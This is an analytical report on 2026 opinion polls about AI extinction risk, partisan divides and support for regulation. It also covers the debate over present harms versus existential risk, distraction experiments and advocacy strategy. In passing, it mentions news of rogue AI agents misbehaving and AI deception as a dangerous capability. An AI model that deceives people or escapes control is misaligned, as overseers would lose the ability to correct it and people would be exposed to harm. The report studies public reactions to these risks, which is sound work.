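| The Economist and YouGov | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
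| Quinnipiac University | Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% from April don't show that fear of extinction rose by 28 points in six months, because the questions were too different. YouGov asked about AI that *will* end the human race, and Quinnipiac about AI that *could potentially threaten* it. Someone could reasonably worry about the second and think the first far-fetched. The polls also treated undecided people differently. In YouGov's survey, 18% chose "not sure", whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided in both polls changes the figures to 54% and 74%, which reduces the gap to 20 points even before accounting for the wording.

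Some people may have chosen "moderate" in the Politico result because they were unsure, since it sounds like the middle of a scale. Someone who does think there is a moderate chance of disaster is judging probability and may not be "terrified", as Landymore's headline puts it. The answers at the two ends are probably more informative. 17% were almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out, nearly as many as the 22% who saw a very small risk or none.

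In a month of headlines about rogue AI, the Quinnipiac poll asked Americans which concerned them more: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, while another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Because the question made respondents choose, some who picked humans may also have been very worried about loss of control. Still, advocates shouldn't assume that the 73% of the public who fear for human survival all fear an AI takeover. Many of them are probably thinking of terrorists, governments or AI companies.

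### What the timing shows about cause

The evidence for a sudden jump in fear is weaker than the headlines made it seem, though the order of events is consistent with the warnings having frightened people. Measuring the effect of a week's news requires asking the same question shortly before and shortly after it, and the four September polls include no such pair of results on human survival. Pollsters and editors were also choosing their subjects because of the news, so there were more alarming results partly because pollsters asked more alarming questions.

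Where a September poll can be compared with an earlier one, opinion changed little. Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in its poll of 30 March. General attitudes had been steady before that too. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. If the warnings had an effect, it was probably on how dangerous people think AI could become, not on how they feel about the AI they already use.

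Still, the rise in concern was probably real. YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" in its report on the poll of 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too, after the same week of warnings, which suggests that American party politics can't be the whole explanation. The polls can't separate the effects of Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and stories about AI agents misbehaving, because all of these reached the public within a few days. Quinnipiac mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" as the background to its poll.

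People seem to have believed the warnings without trusting the people who gave them. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought that AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The polls used different samples, but the two results make sense together. A company that says its product might kill its customers is speaking against its own interest, so people can believe the warning and also trust the company less because of it.

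Whether the rise lasted is less clear. On 8 October, a month after Coxon's post, Ortutay and Sanders reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But Draeger reports that 59% had already told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly, and a 5-point difference between two pollsters could easily be noise. The question was also about pace, not extinction, and people may want slower development because of their jobs or their electricity bills.

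Some later publications rely on older interviews, so they don't show that the fear lasted. Marketplace covered Chapman University's survey of American fears on 20 October, but Chapman collected the data in the spring. The Pew figures at the top of Roser's 16 November comparison date from June. Asking the whole public YouGov's extinction question again, several months after the headlines, would settle whether the fear lasted.

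### The gap between left and right

Liberals have become much more worried about extinction since 2023, but conservatives haven't. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Two polls three years apart can't show when liberals changed their minds, but YouGov also asked the question in April 2026 and broke down the answers by party. In that survey, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. Party isn't the same as ideology, and the 4-point difference between Democrats and Republicans means little because each group contained only 300 to 430 people. But if the parties were that close in April, much of the divide may have developed during the summer or in September.

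If about a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, a 19-point rise among liberals adds only about 5 points to the national average. That would be an important change in one part of the electorate, but YouGov's figure would not come close to Quinnipiac's 73% without a large rise among moderates too.

How wide the gap looks depends on the question.

| Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
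| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, April 2026) | Democrats 52% | Republicans 48% | 4 points |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September 2026) | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 points |
| AI is advanced enough to pause development (Politico, September 2026) | Harris voters 58% | Trump voters 44% | 14 points |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, 2026) | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 points |
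| AI's risks are "very serious" (The Economist and YouGov, September 2026) | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 points |

The gap between the parties is widest on the vaguest question. "AI's risks" can include lost jobs, powerful technology companies and environmental damage, which already divide the parties, so the answers may partly reflect older disagreements. In the Politico poll, Harris and Trump voters differed more over a policy than over the danger itself. They were equally likely to be almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, and a majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of it. Republican voters don't appear to reject the idea of catastrophe, but they are less inclined to treat AI as an urgent problem or to want development stopped.

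One explanation is that liberals and conservatives trust different messengers. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested the message that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies building AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The public warnings in September came largely from the same three men and a former employee of one of them, so if people reacted the same way, we would expect worry to rise mainly among liberals. This is only a guess, because exposure to the September news wasn't randomized.

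Gallup found in 2026 that Republicans' trust in AI had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group, although they were still the most trusting party group. This does not suggest that conservatives are growing more comfortable with AI. Fear of AI is not specific to the left either. In the 2024 British survey, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. Elsey and Moss treat that result cautiously, because Reform voters mentioned climate change much less often, which left more room among their three answers for less common ones.

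### AI among other issues

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

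Voters who expect AI to cause human extinction seem hardly more likely than voters as a whole to rank it among their top two issues. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so but leave AI out of their top two, then only about 2% think extinction likely and rank AI that high. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. The figures are rounded, so the true share could be a little higher or lower.

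Saying these voters "don't care" is probably too harsh. Distant threats do badly whenever pollsters ask for the top issues, as the 2009 climate experiment showed, and some people may say "likely" in a poll without having thought about it much. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect of AI on their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change this. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans wasn't clear from the polls until the Supreme Court ended that right.

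Chapman University's survey, also from the spring of 2026, gives nearly the opposite impression. AI appeared among Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. Fear of AI's effect on politics ranked just below fear of another world war. According to Marketplace, that fear and the fear of AI's effect on the economy both ranked above cyberterrorism, climate change and not having enough money for the future. AI harming the environment ranked just below high medical bills, which were 18th.

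The two surveys are compatible, because Chapman's respondents could report any number of fears, while The Argument's had to choose two issues. The AI fears in Chapman's top ten were also about politics and the economy, which voters already rank highly. A candidate could appeal to both fears without presenting AI as a separate issue.

The 6% figure predates the September warnings, so AI may now rank higher among other issues. An increase in concern wouldn't be enough to show that, because concern about AI and its rank were only weakly connected in June.

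### What people want done

Americans wanted more regulation of AI well before September. In YouGov's April survey, 48% said that AI should be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more, while 4% wanted less regulation. In late September, Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. It also found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. The 86% is more impressive because that question included a specific requirement and a drawback, whereas "guardrails" is vague. But the question left out who would set the standards and what would happen to a company that failed them.

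The public agrees less on how far to slow AI down. When Quinnipiac offered four answers about what American companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But in the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development.

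The polls' different answer options may explain much of the gap between 30% and 48%. The Quinnipiac poll had an option that suited people who are uneasy about AI but reluctant to halt it. In the Politico poll, as Landymore describes it, the alternative to a pause was to keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, which 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters preferred. Given that choice, many people who would rather slow down probably side with a pause. Campaigners for a pause can fairly say that nearly half the public is willing to support one, but fewer people would choose it first.

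Support also becomes less certain when a question concerns a real dispute in Congress. In April, YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. 40% were opposed and 31% were in favor, but 30% weren't sure, a high share for a question that would decide whether most existing proposals for regulating AI could take effect. The Argument found similar uncertainty in views on the economy. Voters said they would back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI turned out to be as damaging as people fear, but the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that few had thought through what such a policy would involve. For example, a basic income of $15,000 a year is a very different proposal from one of $50,000.

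Engagious tested six policies aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe, and respondents supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The policies included a compulsory "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis, stronger export controls on AI chips and a right for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.

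## The case that present-day harms deserve priority in their own right

Some researchers think the public should focus on AI's present harms rather than extinction, however many people fear it. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the 2021 critique of language models, argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat from AI is the damage it already does. They think the catastrophe is a fantasy, so they aren't raising present-day harms to win voters over to the cause of preventing it, a tactic that some people who fear catastrophe favour.

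### Documented harms and the people who bear them

Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers cheat workers out of wages. Establishing these harms requires no forecast. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), Oxford researchers who objected to AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, likewise called such risks "real and here now".

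The harms also tend to fall on people with little power to resist them. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) gives the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses in its child welfare system. The data behind it include a parent's use of public mental health services, but not the same treatment when the parent pays a private therapist for it.

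AI also harms some workers, including people who help to make it. Contractors label toxic material so that chatbots won't reproduce it, work that Hanna and Bender describe as repetitive, badly paid and often traumatic. Bender adds that translators have lost commissions and been offered lower-paid work correcting machine translations instead, though this work isn't correspondingly easier.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, supports part of this argument. They judged that users of AI and the general public are most vulnerable to its risks, while governments and the developers of general-purpose AI are most responsible for dealing with them. The same is true of aircraft and medicines, but those industries have compulsory standards and liability law that give the responsible parties a reason to protect everyone else, and AI mostly lacks such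 rules.

Hanna and Bender's claim that catastrophic risk is imaginary depends on a separate premise, that language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. If so, there is nothing to lose control of. This premise has become much harder to defend as AI systems have grown more capable. But the moral claim can hold without it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can still think that a government's first duty is to the people AI has already harmed.

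### What talk of doom does for the companies

Critics also think warnings of doom benefit the companies that issue them. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price reports in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editorial also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

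Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI included an alarming story about GPT-4 in its system card, a document that describes the model's training and failures, but left out the humans' prompts and interventions. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the magazine suggests that a frightening one works as free advertising.

The advertising theory may explain why a company would exaggerate, but not why people who have left the companies give the same warnings. Hinton quit Google before speaking out, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The September 2026 polls suggest that most Americans don't accept the theory, and that the warnings hadn't weakened public support for regulation.

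Companies could still gain by steering lawmakers towards regulating hypothetical future models instead of the products they already sell. Hanna and Bender make this complaint about the voluntary commitments AI companies gave the Biden administration in the summer of 2023.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, raise a related worry that treating AI as if it were human can shift responsibility from the people who build and run a system to the system itself. After a crash, for example, people may talk about a self-driving car's poor judgment when they should be talking about its developers. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) apply the same criticism to fears about loss of control. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, observed that people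 who compare AI to nuclear weapons never imagine the bombs making decisions.

But a person can be responsible for something that acts on its own, as a dog's owner may be liable when the dog bites a child. People who expect AI systems to escape control can therefore consistently want to hold the makers responsible, and Bender acknowledged that one of the speakers she was criticising sounded as if he partly blamed the companies. Talk of present-day harms can hide responsibility too. Freire and colleagues point out that the phrase "algorithmic bias" sometimes obscures the people who chose the data and designed the system.

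### Who should set the agenda

Another, democratic argument for prioritising present-day harms is that the people AI affects should decide which of its dangers come first. On 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers among those who signed. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while a few corporations sought to shape the rules for their own systems.

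This argument is partly about fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that could leave them without a job or a loan, and partly about knowledge, since a warehouse worker knows things about management software that its designers don't. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, written for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Muldowney (2025) describes a report from Sanders' Senate committee that predicted AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. According to Muldowney, the committee used ChatGPT for the analysis and cited estimates from Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, but didn't speak to any workers facing displacement.

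The argument from expertise is that people can't always see the dangers that threaten them. Price's example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had foreseen the problem six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

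Price derives a "big bang, low bar" rule from cases like this, which says that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Dismissing the danger therefore requires much stronger evidence than investigating it does, and Price argues that *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to supply that evidence.

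One objection is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts this as a reasonable worry in general but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. More importantly, the rule supports taking catastrophic risk seriously, but not putting it first. Price recommends working on short-term and long-term risks together. He also acknowledges that the experts include major figures on both sides.

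The democratic argument also has a gap. If AI could kill everyone, everyone is affected. By September 2026 most Americans were worried about human survival, so if the public set the agenda today, it would probably include both present-day harms and the risk of extinction.

### How experts rank the harms

Experts differ in how they rank AI's dangers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and compared some of their answers with the British public's answers to a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. MIT's panel judged how severe each risk could become.

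| Who answered | What they judged | What came top |
|---|---|---|
| British public, 2023 | Ways AI could have a negative impact on people's lives | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same question | The same three |
| MIT's panel | Severity of harm over five years | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, false information |

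"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could help AI cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons development, and "competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. All three lists include false information and probably some form of computer attack. They otherwise differ largely because the groups were asked different questions. The public and the researchers chose harms that AI could do to people's lives, many of them already common, while MIT's panel considered how bad things could get.

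The researchers chose the same top three harms as the public, but they were much more hopeful. Among them, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. So ignorance of the technology can't be the only reason the public worries about AI, since the people who work on it share many of the same worries.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to describe their biggest worry about AI in their own words. Only 3.4% gave answers about existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

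The result supports Hanna and Bender less than it seems to. Bias was the main worry of only 4.5% of researchers and privacy of 4.0%, barely more than existential risk. In addition, 4.0% mentioned alignment and control (whether AI will act as people want), and 2.0% mentioned superintelligent or sentient systems. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 9%, because some people may be counted twice.

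Naming a greatest worry is also different from estimating a probability. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. A researcher could easily give that estimate and still name criminals as their greatest worry.

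Researchers' main worries depended partly on what they expected AI to become. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most tasks) was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the top worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Different expectations about AGI are probably the main reason the two camps disagree. People who think such AI will never exist will see any effort to control it as wasted, even if it takes no attention from anything else.

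Both expert surveys have weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues invited about 99,500 people who had written AI papers, and only about one in 23 ended up in the results. AI has also become much more capable since July 2024, so researchers might answer differently now. MIT's panelists work on AI risk and may be more worried than AI researchers in general. Many of them also co-wrote the study.

MIT found that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. But its definition of a catastrophe includes any event that causes more than $100 billion in damage, more than a million deaths, or the collapse of democratic norms, so a large enough wave of fraud would qualify. The finding is a reason to regulate AI, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of mass death, let alone extinction.

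### Testing the distraction hypothesis

The dispute over priorities would matter less if people could worry about both kinds of harm at once. The distraction hypothesis is that they can't, or at least that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present-day harms. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists make this complaint about tech leaders. The hypothesis is plausible because attention is limited, but in 2023 people on both sides mostly asserted their view without testing it.

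Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

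One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. They then realised that this "capability" question might mix up two judgments, so in the second experiment they asked separately how probable each harm was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). They used all three measures in the third experiment.

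The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings, with positive numbers for increases. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. These p-values are adjusted upwards because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, some of which would have seemed to succeed by luck.

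| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | No figure | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | No figure | No figure | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | No figure | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | No figure | No figure | +0.14 (0.56) |
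| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | No figure | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | No figure | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the numbers in the last four rows should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about what AI could do to humanity, with no consistent sign that they worried less about anything else.

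The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. After reading about the end of humanity, people may have found a biased decision minor by comparison. Study 3 used a larger sample and found a small rise instead, so the fall was probably due to chance. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate more statements. Even if the effect was real, it was less than 5% of the length of the scale.

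In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whatever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they were picturing human extinction. A ten-point scale may not leave enough room between "very bad" and "the worst thing possible".

Ratings are also a fairly weak test of distraction, because they don't force a choice between harms. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures in their earlier experiments, but their main test of the hypothesis uses only the three ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through weeks of alarming news, as people did in September 2026.

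### Attention in law, funding and the news

The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction changes which laws politicians write, which projects foundations fund or which stories newsrooms cover. The best available evidence on those questions is what happened in 2023, after GPT-4 and the open letters made existential risk a topic of public debate.

American policymakers gave present-day harms considerable attention that year. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. The British summit fits the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers justified this by saying that existing international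 processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

Funders also kept supporting the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave Hanna's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

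Public interest in the critics also held up. Bender and several others gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring's coverage of existential risk than before it. In Google search data since January 2022, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they typically vary), searches for Bender rose by about 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by about 0.3. These figures are adjusted for changes in general interest in AI. Searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and most other topics showed no clear effect.

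This evidence is only suggestive. The same news event could have led people to search for both Bender and extinction. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have committed some of the 2023 money before the subject became prominent. We also don't know how much more attention present-day harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, a severe distraction effect should have shown up in these figures, and apart from the summit and perhaps copyright, it's hard to find signs of one.

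Learning that a technology is dangerous in one way seldom reassures people about its other dangers, and Travis M.'s study found that people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about the rest. The remedies can also overlap. Brauner and Chan argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats, and the letter to Sunak said that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, said he had been wrong that warnings about extinction would distract from present harms. He thought this had not happened in individual opinion or in the coalitions that influence policy.

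Bender and Hanna haven't been persuaded. In their May 2026 podcast episode, they discussed a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders had hosted the week before. Hanna complained that Sanders spent most of the event on doom and mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. They also noted that the Senate had devoted one of its nine AI Insight Forums entirely to existential risk. Maréchal added that effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much of the work on AI catastrophe, were putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

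These are fair examples of limited attention, because a panel has only so many minutes. But one forum in nine is a modest share, and Sanders used the same panel to complain that the Senate had held no serious discussions of the existential threat. He hadn't neglected workers either. A few weeks earlier, he had held a press conference with union leaders that Maréchal said was mostly "on point".

The argument about money is harder to answer. A politician who relies on a donor has a reason to adopt the donor's priorities, and a family that loses its benefits because of faulty software can't fund a primary campaign. That imbalance remains even though voters can worry about two things at once.

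## The case for leading with everyday harms to win public support

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want campaigners to start with jobs, children and electricity bills, because they think this is the best way to win rules that would prevent one. "My primary concern is x-risk," says John Sherman, a former video producer who now runs a group that warns the public about AI, in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Sherman imagines a family in Ohio whose members could all want limits on AI companies without thinking about extinction. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a construction job.

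### The argument in four steps

Trippenbach and colleagues set out this strategy in detail in November 2025.

| Step | Claim | Support they offer | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governments act on issues that voters rank highly, and leave the rest to lobbyists and officials | Research on civil rights, climate and guns | Evidence on other issues, inference for AI |
| 2 | Warnings about extinction don't raise AI's rank | Few web searches, no mass movement after three years of warnings, last place in a message test | Evidence of a weak response by 2025, inference about the reasons |
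| 3 | Everyday harms do raise it | Polls on jobs and relationships, a surge in searches after a teenager's suicide, the top places in the same message test | Evidence of concern and interest, inference about salience |
| 4 | The rules people then demand also reduce catastrophic risk | Overlap between the remedies, and a comparison with environmental policy | Inference |

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and the British government's AI summit that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. These data are open to interpretation, because people who look up a news story haven't necessarily changed their political priorities.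 Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative.

Interest in one harm may spread to another. In the same data, searches for "AI extinction" also rose that August, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide coverage. If they are right, news of a teenager's death increased curiosity about extinction more than an international summit had.

The public may also have responded weakly to extinction warnings because few people had heard them. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most laypeople and policymakers don't know about extinction risk from AI at all. Alfour designed ControlAI's plan for telling them, so this is also a defence of that plan. Many more people heard the warnings in September 2026, but the polls that followed measured concern, not how AI ranked among other issues.

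Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation instead. They think people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that this explanation is "inferential" because the research behind it concerns other subjects.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people so anxious that they defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people will notice but then dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about superintelligence. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message.

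In a typical experiment on the theory, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a few minutes of distraction, they rate the writer of an essay criticising their country. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will judge the writer more harshly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes an influential review of 277 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and such reactions. But the paper's own five studies didn't reproduce the effect. In the first, with 203 participants, people who had written about their own death gave the writer an average of 3.55 on a seven-point scale, and everyone else gave 3.56.

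That study is also unusually relevant to the question about AI, because 47 of the participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending. Their answers didn't differ reliably from those of people who wrote about dental pain. But a group of 47 is too small to rule out a modest effect, and one of many further analyses suggested that this group judged the author more harshly than people who had written about their own death.

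Larger projects leave the theory in doubt without disproving it. *Many Labs 4* (2019) tried to reproduce a classic result with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories and failed, although *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* notes that supporters of the theory think the analysis probably missed a real effect. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 studies and concluded that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious. It advised researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in people's reactions, compared with 12% for the older figure of 0.35. The doubt is about what people do after they are made to think about death. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, did confirm, with 3,447 participants, that researchers can prompt such thoughts.

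Even if the theory is right, judging an essay harshly is very different from ignoring a warning. Someone who responds to thoughts of death by clinging to their values might become more hostile to AI companies if those values include distrust of billionaires.

Research on frightening messages is more directly relevant, and it doesn't support the claim that they backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The analysis found no conditions in which the messages had the opposite effect. The messages mentioned death in 89 of the studies, and the data supported none of three predictions from terror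 management theory about when this would help or hurt.

But many of these messages were about health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated. The messages worked better when they assured people that their actions would be effective, but one person can do very little about superintelligence. Sherman similarly says the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference", not persuading them that superintelligence is bad. Advocates who warn about extinction may therefore need to request something people believe will help, such as calling a legislator about a particular bill, more than they need a gentler subject.

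*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small test of the extinction message. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. This is weak evidence about the general public, because people who can't bear to think about extinction would probably have stayed at home. The survey also had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone later took action. Still, the newcomers showed no sign of the dismissal that Trippenbach and colleagues expected.

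### Misjudging exponential growth

When something keeps doubling, people tend to expect it to grow by the same amount each time. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person an hour, and the length of task it can handle doubles every six months. After six months it can handle two-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every six months will predict seven-hour tasks after three years, but the correct answer is 64 hours. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error makes scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic and easy to dismiss.

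People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is well established. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* traces the evidence back to the 1970s and notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make this error. Knowing about it doesn't help much. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants expected other people to underestimate the growth in cases, yet they showed the same bias themselves.

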